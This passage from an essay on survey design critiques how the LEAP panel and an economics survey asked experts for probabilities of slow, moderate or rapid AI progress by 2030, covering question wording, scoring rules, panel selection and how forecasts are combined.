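- With stagnation added as a fourth option, it is 14.5%.
- With four options because the writer has split rapid progress into two versions, the two together get 22%.

Nobody has measured the right weight for LEAP's panel, so the example is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size. With three options, the bias pulls every answer towards 33%. Every group in both surveys gave rapid progress an average probability below that, so the bias would have raised their estimates. With the weight in the example, a reported 20% would mean a real belief of about 14%. The missing stagnation option would then affect the rapid figure after all, but only by two or three points.

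*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but the second brings more causes to mind. In the paper's experiments, people judged a possibility more likely when the question listed its components (called "unpacking" it) and less likely when the question unpacked the alternative.

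In the theory, each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of one description is its support divided by the total for both. If rapid progress has a support of 2 and everything else has 8, the judged probability of rapid progress is 20%. If a longer text about rapid progress raises its support to 3, the probability becomes 3 out of 11, or 27%. If the writer instead lists several ways progress could stall, and the support for the alternative rises to 10, the probability drops to 2 out of 12, or 17%.

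LEAP's design offers some protection here, because all three texts are several paragraphs long and cover the same domains. A survey that described rapid progress in detail and grouped everything else as "slower than this" would probably get higher estimates for rapid progress. Partition dependence would also raise those estimates, and it is at least partly separate from the effect of unpacking. Fox and Clemen found that the usual explanations for unpacking effects, such as the listed items coming to mind more easily, could not fully account for their results.

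Unpacking does not always raise probabilities, though. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* discusses later findings in which people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". One explanation, which Sloman and colleagues proposed in 2004, is that people think mostly about the listed examples and neglect the rest of the category. A film contract for a novel and a robot plumber are unusual examples of what very capable AI might do. If readers think mainly about those, the details could lower their estimates for rapid progress. It is hard to tell in advance whether such details would raise or lower estimates overall.

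### Building scenarios from separate factors

LEAP's scenarios are ordered from slower to faster progress, with AI improving in every domain from one scenario to the next. This suits a question about the pace of progress, but it leaves out a world in which AI is very capable and, for example, a treaty limits its development. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used another method for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), a set of scenarios for policymakers.

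CFG's team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, such as where governments and companies invest. It cut these to nine, choosing factors as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Each remaining factor is defined as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

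Many scenario exercises combine two factors, each with two possible outcomes, to get four scenarios. The team used nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations, and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or less relevant to policy. For example, it ruled out an escalating AI race between the US and Chinese governments in a world without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would race without the gains from such automation. That rule alone removes 128 combinations. The team grouped the rest into about ten stories, wrote them year by year, and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's GO-Science, similarly builds five stories from six uncertainties.

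The method produced the kind of floor that Bouchard wanted. In one of CFG's "The Plateau" scenarios, a very large training run in 2027 brings disappointing returns and progress stalls in 2028. The method also lets capability, safety and international rivalry vary separately, which LEAP's ladder cannot do.

This method cannot easily produce a set of probabilities. The team left out some combinations that it considered plausible but less useful to policymakers. One was a world in which powerful AI models are freely available for download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Probabilities for the published stories would therefore not add up to 100%. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously.

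A survey designer could still borrow the first half of the method and ask forecasters about the factors themselves, but this is manageable only with a few factors. Three yes-or-no factors make eight possible worlds, which a forecaster can describe completely with seven probabilities, while nine factors would require 511 probabilities.

### Tests for a draft

Most of these problems lie in how other people understand the draft, so writers can't find them by rereading it. A pilot survey can find them fairly cheaply.

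1. Give readers a dozen short descriptions of possible worlds in 2030 and ask which scenario each one matches best. The list should include a complete stall, a world far beyond the rapid scenario, and one with superhuman programmers but clumsy robots. Where readers split, the instructions need weights for the domains or a rule for breaking ties.

2. Ask which scenario best describes AI today, and which items in the lowest scenario already exist. If some readers tick nearly everything and others almost nothing, the forecasts for 2030 will partly measure disagreement about the present.

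3. Show everyone all the scenarios, but ask half the readers for a probability for each and the other half only for the chance that rapid matches best. The texts and the borders between them are the same, so the averages should be too. In the example of partition dependence above, they would differ by five points. If answers vary about as much as those of LEAP's experts, roughly 140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. A panel as large as LEAP's, with its 339 experts, could manage that.

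4. Ask for the probability of each capability before showing the bundle. When Tversky and Kahneman had people estimate the share of men over 55 before the share who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, conjunction errors fell from 65% to 31%. The separate answers also set a limit on the scenario's probability. Someone who gives each of five capabilities a 10% chance expects half a capability on average. If rapid requires at least four, that person can't consistently give it more than 12.5%, however closely the capabilities are linked.

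5. Delete one striking detail, such as the plumbing or the film contract, from half the copies. Neither detail should do much to decide which scenario fits best, so a large change in the estimates would mean that readers are reacting to the example rather than to the level of capability it was meant to illustrate. The writer should then replace it with something more ordinary and run the test again.

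## Wording the question so that the answer is a probability

Even when scenarios are well written, a survey must ask for their probabilities to get them, and the first LEAP wave did not. Murphy and colleagues asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The 23% for experts in 2025 and the 26% for the public are therefore average forecasts of the share of panelists who will choose rapid progress, although the researchers first published them as chances of rapid progress.

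### How a vote forecast became a "23% chance"

The first version of the LEAP report, released on 10 November 2025, described the question inconsistently. The appendix had the wording that respondents saw. According to a footnote, the question asked for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario, but in the main text, the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance without mentioning the panel's vote or the best-match rule.

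The press repeated the number in that form. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* (2025) reported that experts gave the technology leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

On 20 November, Bouchard, who had already criticised the slow scenario, also objected that the question doesn't measure how sure experts are of their answers. One expert might be 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow", and another might be 99% sure, but both should answer 30%. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast. From a prediction that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, you can't work out the probability that he wins the election, which could be 70% or 90%.

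titotal, who writes on the EA Forum under that name, took up the argument with the institute. By 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and the launch post. The new sentence is that, in the average expert's view, 23% of LEAP panellists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. Titotal then published a full account, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025).

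Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, told titotal that the point was useful but did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. Titotal agreed that the rest of the report was still sound, since this was one question out of 18. But it was the closest the survey came to asking whether AI will transform the world soon, and people often pick single numbers out of long reports.

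The correction changed only the description of the question, and respondents may have misread the question itself. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents have to estimate. Titotal thinks many of them gave the probability of rapid progress instead. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said he had misdescribed the question as being about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. Murphy and colleagues excluded a different question, on AI tutoring in schools, from their analysis because respondents had misinterpreted it so often. If most respondents misread the scenario question too, the original sentence may describe their beliefs better than the corrected one.

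### Three questions that sound alike

Titotal separated three questions that the report had mixed up. They need names, because the rest of the argument depends on keeping them apart:

- The world question: will progress be rapid?
- The verdict question: will "rapid" be the panel's most common choice?
- The share question: what share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The researchers asked the share question, described the verdict question in their footnote, and reported the results as answers to the world question.

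To see how the verdict question differs from the world question, take titotal's example of an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, this expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so. If it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will call it rapid. The panel can therefore reach a "rapid" verdict in two ways:

- Progress is rapid and the panel recognises it: 0.23 × 0.90 = 21%.
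- Progress is not rapid and the panel gets it wrong: 0.77 × 0.20 = 15%.

The expert should answer the verdict question with 36%, though they believe the probability is 23%. The gap shrinks as the panel becomes more reliable. If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether the true answer is yes or no, the expert's answer is 28%. With a 2% chance, it is 24%. An expert who trusts the panel's judgment can therefore give nearly the same answer to the verdict question and the world question.

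### What a vote share implies about a probability

The share question is harder to interpret, because individual panellists can disagree even when the panel's verdict is certain. Let *p* be the expert's probability of rapid progress. Let *h* be the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *f* the share that will choose it if progress is not. According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, so an expert who answers *s* should expect a penalty of

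*p*(*s* − *h*)² + (1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)².

The penalty is lowest where its slope, 2*p*(*s* − *h*) + 2(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*), equals zero. Solving for *s* gives the best answer:

*s* = *p·h* + (1 − *p*)*·f*.

The best answer is the average of the two possible vote shares, weighted by how likely each one is. With *p* at 23%, *h* at 90% and *f* at 20%, it is 36%. (Titotal works this example with a panel of 57 people but uses two different counts for the second case, 13 and 11, so percentages are safer.)

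The verdict question also gave 36%, but there the 90% was the chance that the panel as a whole would recognise rapid progress, whereas here it is the share of panellists who would. Suppose each of 101 panellists has an independent 70% chance of recognising rapid progress. About 70% of them will then choose "rapid", but the chance that a majority will is close to 100%. Ordinary disagreement therefore distorts the share question much more than the verdict question.

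The expert also does not expect a vote share of 36%, since the vote will come out at either 90% or 20%. This puzzled Bouchard, who imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. Nearly all will say yes, or nearly all will say no. Bouchard reasoned that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%, and someone who gives it a 49% chance should answer 0%.

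That reasoning is right if the penalty is the plain distance between the forecast and the result, which rewards people for reporting the more likely outcome. With a squared penalty, the best answers are 51% and 49%. The panel is unanimous in this example (*h* is 100% and *f* is 0%), so the formula reduces to *s* = *p*, and the share question measures exactly what the researchers wanted. But respondents would have to know how the survey penalises errors and work out the best answer in the middle of a long questionnaire, which Titotal saw no reason to expect.

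To get from an answer back to a belief, rearrange the formula:

*p* = (*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

The table shows what an answer of 23% would imply under different assumptions about the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (*h*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not (*f*) | Implied probability of rapid progress (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 5% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 15% | 11% |
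| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The result depends heavily on *f*, because most experts think progress probably won't be rapid. An expert who is certain it won't be, but expects 23% of the panel to say it was, should also answer 23%. Conversely, if 40% of the panel would not call progress rapid even if it was, an expert who answers 23% could believe the probability is 33%.

The two kinds of error cancel when *p*(1 − *h*) equals (1 − *p*)*f*. For an expert who puts the probability of rapid progress at 23% and expects 85% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, the false-alarm rate *f* would have to be about 4.5%. Panellists would need to agree more than they have so far to keep the rate that low, since some already considered the slow scenario achieved in 2025. If everyone had answered the share question as written, the average belief would therefore probably have been below 23%.

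### Why researchers ask about a panel at all

The simplest fix would be to ask only the world question, but then nobody could score the answers, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A panel's vote provides a result to score against, so researchers can pay for accurate forecasts and eventually find out which groups forecast best. Titotal accepted this as a reason to include some scoreable questions, but argued that a survey of experts should also record what they believe.

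LEAP's second wave is an example of panel resolution. Panellists forecast what percentage of experts will agree, at the end of 2030, that each of several problems, such as making up plausible but false information, is still a serious limitation of AI. In January 2031 the institute will ask the panel to agree or disagree with each item. If the panel has changed by then, Murphy and colleagues plan to reweight the answers to match its original mix of professions, or recruit a similar panel. Whether a limitation is "serious" is partly a matter of opinion, so it makes sense to forecast how experts will divide on it.

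Another argument for panel questions is that they draw on what people know about their peers. Karger gave the example of Bob, a stubborn man who will call progress rapid no matter what happens. Bob's own verdict is worthless, but he may still know how other experts will judge, and asking him about them separates his view from theirs. Titotal replied that a single question cannot separate the two, because someone who answers 50% may trust the panel and think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think panellists will answer at random. A commenter on titotal's post added that asking about other people can also make respondents less tempted to give a socially acceptable answer.

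In the discussion under Bouchard's post, Murphy defended presenting the results as probabilities by citing two papers on "intersubjective" scoring, which grades people against other people's judgments. The first, *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov, Ungar and Krause, 2017), proposes scoring each forecast against a stand-in, such as the average forecast of a good crowd, instead of waiting for the event. If the crowd's average is 30%, a forecast of 20% gets a penalty of (0.20 − 0.30)², or 0.01. Honest reporting still minimizes a forecaster's expected penalty if the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that the forecaster expects it to equal their own probability on average.

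*Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, describes a way to reward forecasters on questions that may never have a checkable answer. Forecasters earn rewards for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group, which has the same task. If the groups cannot coordinate, the best way for each forecaster to predict the other group's forecasts is to try carefully to find the right answer. In an experiment on questions that did have checkable answers, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those made when rewards depended on the real outcomes.

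Both papers support using other people's judgments to motivate forecasters, but neither justifies reading a vote share as a probability. In both methods, the researcher compares each person's probability forecast with other people's probabilities, whereas LEAP compared a percentage with a future vote. By the 2017 paper's standard, that vote is an unbiased stand-in only if *p·h* + (1 − *p*)*·f* equals *p*, meaning that the two kinds of error cancel out.

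When forecasters are scored against today's crowd, someone with good information that nobody else has gets a worse score for using it, because the crowd's forecast doesn't reflect it. LEAP avoids this weakness by scoring forecasts against the judgment of a panel in 2030. That panel will know much more about what actually happened, so a correct minority view from 2025 can still score well.

Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) solves a different problem, which is how to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Each respondent gives an opinion and predicts how everyone else will answer. Respondents score higher for accurate predictions and for opinions that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

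Suppose 30% of a panel thinks progress will be rapid, but the typical prediction was that only 20% would think so. Each person who gave that opinion scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about +0.41. The typical prediction for the opposite opinion was 80%, but only 70% gave it, so each of them scores the natural logarithm of 70/80, or about −0.13.

Prelec's method rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who expects rapid progress has a reason to believe that view is more common than others assume, and so should expect it to be "surprisingly common". The same is true of someone who doesn't. Prelec's result requires a large group with shared background assumptions, and answering honestly is the best strategy only if others do so too. The method also doesn't show whether an honest opinion is correct. Its most useful feature for LEAP is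 that it collects each person's own view as well as their prediction about others, because LEAP's scenario question collected only the prediction.

### What the economic effects survey asked

The economic effects survey asked respondents to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy experts choosing the scenario that best matched AI progress at the end of 2030. Respondents then gave "the probability that a given scenario will be the most commonly selected option". They were told to consider uncertainty about both how capable AI will be and how much experts might disagree about a given level of capability.

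This wording is clearly better, because its answer is a probability and, if the panel is reliable, is close to the answer to the world question. Its one weakness is that, with three options, the most common choice can win with little more than a third of the votes. If 34% choose "rapid" and the rest divide evenly between "slow" and "moderate", the verdict is "rapid" even though 66% of the panel thought progress was slower. For a yes-or-no question about household robots in the same survey, the researchers used the panel's median member instead. That rule would suit the scenarios too, because they run in order from slow to rapid. In the example, it would give a verdict of "moderate".

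The instructions also included LEAP's preliminary results from June 2025, in which the average expert expected 29.8% of panellists to choose "slow", 47.9% "moderate" and 22.3% "rapid". Respondents therefore saw vote shares just before they gave probabilities. These figures may have anchored their answers, but the average answers still leaned more towards slow progress than the figures did.

Different panels and dates may explain part of why LEAP's estimates for rapid progress were higher, but the wording may also have contributed, at least for the first LEAP wave. Take the economists' average probabilities: 38.6% for slow, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. Now imagine that the panel in 2030 will split as follows:

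| If the best match is really… | Choose "slow" | Choose "moderate" | Choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Moderate | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Rapid | 5% | 20% | 75% |

The expected share for "rapid" is then 0.386 × 5 + 0.474 × 15 + 0.140 × 75, or about 20%. People with the same beliefs would therefore answer 14% to the verdict question and 20% to the share question. That difference would account for about six of the nine points between the economists' 14% and the LEAP experts' 23%. It would explain much less of the gap for slow progress, where the answer falls only from 39% to 37%. The split is invented, so the example shows only that wording could plausibly matter as much as who was on the panel.

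### How far wording and format can move an answer

No published study has tested different wordings of the scenario question. Other surveys about AI have compared wordings of the same question, and the answers sometimes differed greatly.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example, from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One group of researchers forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also over 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

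This is strange because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. But the two versions differed by more than one word. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the occupations version, people first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could easily have led them to give a later date. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, so the gap is better evidence that the whole presentation affects answers than that the word "occupation" does.

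The same survey offers a cleaner comparison between two answer formats. Half the researchers gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the pattern in the original answers. Those asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

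Scenario questions for 2030 fix the date and ask for a percentage. Asking experts instead for the year in which rapid progress becomes likely might produce earlier forecasts. A survey could check this by randomly assigning half the panel to each format.

People who quote a survey can also choose the version of the question they prefer. Adamczewski found evidence that the 2047 figure for tasks has received far more coverage than the 2116 figure for occupations. He recommends combining the two questions. His own analysis does this, and also combines individual answers differently, giving a 50% chance by 2073. A single figure prevents selective quotation but hides the disagreement between the two versions, so it is better to report both results.

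The largest difference appeared when the answer scale changed. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about the risk of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. Because the second version both changed the scale and added examples, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

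Murphy replied that the problem came from measuring very low probabilities, not from question wording in general, and said that LEAP was running its own tests of framing. That seems right for the headline figure, because percentages work reasonably well around 20% and errors in very low answers have little effect on an average. If a tenth of the panel answered 5% but meant almost zero, the average would be too high by only half a point. The problem is serious for anyone who wants to know what the most sceptical experts think, because people who believe the chance is 1 in 100 and people who believe it is 1 in 100,000 may both write 1% on a percentage scale.

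### A recommended set of questions

Titotal proposed asking respondents for their own probabilities, the chance of each panel verdict, and the share of the panel that would agree with them. The questions below follow that plan, with changes to address the problems described above.

| Question | What it measures | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the probability that the world at the end of 2030 will match each scenario better than the other two? | The respondent's own belief | Fixed fee |
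| 2. Experts will choose the best match at the end of 2030. What is the probability that the median expert's choice will be slow, moderate or rapid? | The expected verdict | By squared error, once the panel has voted |
| 3. Suppose you are convinced at the end of 2030 that progress was rapid. What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? What if you are convinced it was not? | Expected disagreement (*h* and *f*) | Fixed fee |

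The answer to the first question is the number to publish. Nobody can score it, but the second question gives respondents a financial reason to think carefully about much the same thing. Titotal considered the third question scoreable too, but its condition depends on what the respondent thinks in 2030, and a respondent with money at stake could claim whichever view made the earlier forecast look better. Paying a fixed fee instead removes this incentive to misreport.

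The third question is the best one to drop, or to give to only part of the panel, if the survey gets too long. It is mainly useful for detecting people who confuse a vote share with a probability. Someone who gives rapid progress 15%, with *h* at 80% and *f* at 10%, should expect a vote share of 20.5%. If they also answer 15% to LEAP's original share question, they probably read it as a question about probability. Asking a few hundred people both questions would show how common the mistake is and give a rough idea of how to read the 2025 results.

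A few changes to the layout would help as well:

- Repeat the question directly above the answer boxes, after the scenarios, so that nobody has to remember it for three pages.
- Include a practice item. For example: "You are sure that progress will not be rapid, but you expect one expert in ten to say it was. What should you answer to question 1?" The correct answer is 0%, and people who write 10% need a clearer explanation.
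- Show the odds next to each percentage, such as "5% (1 in 20)", and accept answers below 1%. Leave out examples like lightning strikes, which may pull answers towards very small numbers.
- Put any results from earlier surveys after the forecast, and let people revise their answer if they want to. The first answer is then free of the anchor, and the revision shows how strong the anchor is.

If there is room for only one question, the second is the best choice. Researchers can score it, and its answer is a probability that will be close to the respondent's own belief as long as the panel is likely to judge correctly. The write-up should repeat the question's wording when it reports the number: "On average, experts gave a 15% probability that the median panellist will choose 'rapid' in 2030." The sentence is clumsy, but a journalist who shortens it to "a 15% chance of rapid progress" will not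 be far wrong.

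## Choosing the panel and combining its answers

The published figure depends on who answers and how researchers combine the answers, even when the scenarios are good and the question is clear. In early 2026 the median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, while the median economist in the economic effects survey gave it 10%. The average in the second group was 14%.

### Recruitment and pay

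Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists, AI industry staff and AI policy researchers, and 147 of them completed the survey. The team then used public information, partly gathered by an AI system, to check that each person met its criteria. Economists, for example, needed a doctorate and either enough citations or a post at a top-100 institution. The team kept 121 experts, or 2.5% of those contacted. A much higher share of superforecasters took part, 38 of the 54 invited.

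LEAP had better response rates, perhaps because each survey takes less than an hour. Of the 773 economists on Murphy and colleagues' lists, 66 (9%) completed at least one survey, as did 11% of the policy specialists but only 3% of the people in the AI industry. Invitees could also recommend colleagues, which added 172 names.

| | Economic effects survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | $100 an hour, for 5 to 10 hours | $2,000 a year, or about $167 a survey |
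| Superforecasters | $60 an hour, for 5 to 10 hours | $1,000 a year, or about $83 a survey |
| Public | $30, later raised to $40 | $8 a survey |
| Prizes | Best written explanations | Accuracy, and best written explanations |

LEAP's accuracy prizes should encourage careful forecasts on questions that resolve within months. They probably encourage less care on the scenario question, which nobody can score until the end of 2030. In the economic effects survey, respondents earned nothing extra for accuracy.

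### What self-selection could do

Both teams found that the people who answered differed from the people they had invited. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of invitees. If both groups expect faster progress than other experts do, which is plausible, having too many of the first raises the panel's probability of rapid progress, and having too few of the second lowers it.

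Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to respondents with effective altruist ties and more to employees of leading companies, until each group's share was close to its share of the invitees. Their headline results hardly changed.

If a group's share of the panel is 14 points too high, the panel's average moves by 14% of the gap between that group's average answer and everyone else's. Suppose people with effective altruist ties gave rapid progress a 35% chance on average and the others gave it 18%. The panel's average would be 22.8% if people with those ties made up 28% of respondents, and 20.4% if they made up 14%. The two groups would have to differ by about 36 points to add five points to the average.

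In the economic effects survey, the economists who answered were less experienced and more often European than those invited: 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers by experience and region, so the most heavily weighted economist counts about 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted. The paper reports the economists' scenario answers twice, apparently with and without weights, and the median for rapid progress is 10% both times. Weighting made more difference to some of the long-range economic forecasts. For example, it lowered the economists' median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, assuming rapid progress, from 58% to 55%.

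These tests are reassuring about age, region and employer, but weighting can only correct for things the researchers can observe. They can't observe which invited economists think AI is mostly hype, and those economists have little reason to spend eight hours on a survey about it. Suppose half the invitees give rapid progress a 5% chance and half give it 25%, so the true average is 15%. If the second half is twice as likely to reply, the survey average will be 18.3%. Weighting by age and region won't correct this error if the two halves have the same ages and live in the same places.

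A cheap way to check would be to pick 200 non-respondents at random, offer them a good fee, and ask them only the scenario question. Many would still refuse, but a two-minute task should attract some of the people who had no interest in an eight-hour one.

### Returning answers for revision

Karger and colleagues also checked the answers for consistency and emailed experts and superforecasters whose forecasts failed a check. The most important check compares a person's overall forecast with their forecasts for the three scenarios. Someone who expects growth of 2% with slow progress, 2.5% with moderate and 4% with rapid cannot consistently expect 5% overall, because one of the three scenarios has to be the best match. If respondents did not correct this error, the team dropped their forecasts for that outcome.

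After the revisions, the team could use the 2030 growth forecasts of 66 of the 69 economists. It had not contacted the members of the public, and could use the forecasts of only 295 of the 401. The checks mostly concern the economic forecasts, and all 69 economists remain in the scenario results.

Some checks flagged answers that were only unusual, such as a forecast that AI would have the opposite effect from the one more than 85% of respondents expected. The emails told people they could keep any forecast they believed, but a message from the organisers about an odd answer may still push people towards the majority, and a forecasting survey needs unusual views. The effect here seems to have been small, as the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress was 3.5% before the process and 3.3% after it. Careful organisers could send back only contradictions and likely typing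 errors, and publish the results with and without the revisions.

### Why medians don't add up and averages run high

In early 2026, the median probabilities from LEAP's experts were 23.7% for slow progress, 50.2% for moderate and 20.0% for rapid, which add up to only 93.9%. An invented panel of three shows how medians can add up to less than 100%.

| Respondent | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
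|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Average | 33.3% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 100% |

Each respondent strongly favours a different scenario, so the median leaves out the high answer in every column. Real panels disagree less neatly, and the LEAP medians fall about six points short of 100% rather than 40. Dividing each LEAP median by 0.939 brings the total to 100% and raises rapid progress to 21.3%. This is reasonable if someone needs the numbers for a calculation, but the rescaled figures are no longer the panel's median answers.

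The average for rapid progress is usually higher than the median because answers can be further above the median than below it. The economists in the economic effects survey had a median of 10%, so an answer could be at most 10 points below it but up to 90 points above. A quarter of them answered 20% or more, which helped raise the average to 14.0%. The public was an exception, with an average of 18.1% and a median of 19%.

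Karger and colleagues use the economists' average of 14% as the headline figure in their summary of the survey. Comparing that average with LEAP's median of 20% suggests a six-point gap between the two groups of economists, but their medians are ten points apart.

### Three ways to combine five forecasts

Suppose five people give rapid progress 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The average is 19.4% and the median is 10%.

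A third method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% forecast means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The five forecasts become 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.135, which converts back to a probability of 11.9% (0.135 divided by 1.135).

The three methods react differently when one person changes their mind:

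| Forecasts | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10, 20, 60% | 19.4% | 10% | 11.9% |
| The highest rises from 60% to 90% | 25.4% | 10% | 16.2% |
| The lowest falls from 2% to 0.1% | 19.0% | 10% | 6.9% |

When one answer changes from 2% to 0.1%, the average barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by almost half because that answer's odds are about 20 times smaller. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero. This makes the method risky for surveys in which people type percentages into a box, because some people who enter 0% or 1% haven't thought about the difference.

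Each method has some support in research. Murphy and colleagues, in a review of work on combining forecasts, note that a simple median performs quite well in many settings. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes a close relative of the geometric mean of odds as arguably more reasonable than the plain average. The average has a known weakness. Forecasters are "reliable" if things they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time, and *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) proves that a weighted average of different reliable forecasts is never reliable itself. It stays too close to the base rate, the probability that someone with no special information would give.

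For the scenario question, the average is still the most practical headline figure, because the scenarios' averages add up to 100%. The median and the range of the middle half of the answers should appear next to it, so that readers can see whether a few high answers pulled the average up.

### Pushing the result towards the extremes

Averaged forecasts stay too close to the base rate because people know different things. Suppose rain has a base rate of 50%. One forecaster sees only dark clouds and says 70%, and another sees only a falling barometer and also says 70%. Someone who knew about both clues should be more confident than either forecaster, and if the clues are independent, the right answer is about 84%. Moving a combined forecast away from the base rate in this way is called "extremizing".

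*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* shows that moving a combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm on any non-trivial problem. This is less useful for rapid AI progress than it sounds, because forecasts should move away from the base rate, according to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. That means moving towards 0% or 100% only when the base rate is 50%.

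Take two experts who each give rapid progress 20% on the basis of independent evidence:

- If the base rate is 10%, both have found evidence in favour of rapid progress. Each has raised the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Applying that factor twice gives odds of 0.56, or 36%.
- If the base rate is 33%, both have found evidence against it. Each has cut the odds from 1/2 to 1/4, and halving them twice gives 1/8, or 11%.
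- If both experts have read the same papers and seen the same benchmark results, there is nothing to add, and the answer stays at 20%.

Nobody knows the base rate for AI matching a description like the rapid scenario within five years, and the experts share much of their evidence. Standard extremizing, which moves a combined forecast away from 50%, would lower the panel's 20%, even though the correct adjustment might be to raise it. Publishing the 20% unadjusted is safer.

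### Averaging percentiles or averaging probabilities

Anyone combining forecasts of a quantity, such as growth, must also choose how to average them. Suppose one forecaster's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are 1%, 2% and 3%, and another's are 5%, 6% and 7%. Averaging the percentiles one by one gives 3%, 4% and 5%. The combined forecast is as narrow as each original, but it is centred on 4%, which both forecasters consider very unlikely.

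The alternative is to average the two forecasters' probabilities that growth will fall below each possible rate. If both forecasters' distributions are bell-shaped, the combined distribution has a 10th percentile of about 1.3% and a 90th of about 6.7%. It is much wider and has two humps, because averaging probabilities assumes each forecaster is equally likely to be the one to trust.

Averaging percentiles gives a narrower range than pooling probabilities whenever forecasters disagree about the centre. The surveys instead take the median at each percentile, which has a similar effect. For the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030, LEAP's expert medians at the 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. When Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' probabilities, those percentiles were 7.3% and 34.6%.

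Karger and colleagues use the percentile method for their main results because they regard each person's percentiles as noisy estimates of the true ones, and combining them should cancel some of the noise. They cite a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler as evidence that the method may also be more accurate than pooling probabilities. Murphy and colleagues also warn that pooling probabilities is not always best for accuracy, since pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. Pooling does show more clearly how far apart the experts are, and the wider forecast it produces may help if individual forecasters are overconfident.

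### Shared uncertainty or two camps

An average of 20% can describe very different panels. All 100 members might say 20%, or 80 might say 1% and the other 20 say 96%. The second panel's median is 1%, and its geometric mean of odds is equivalent to a probability of 4.6%.

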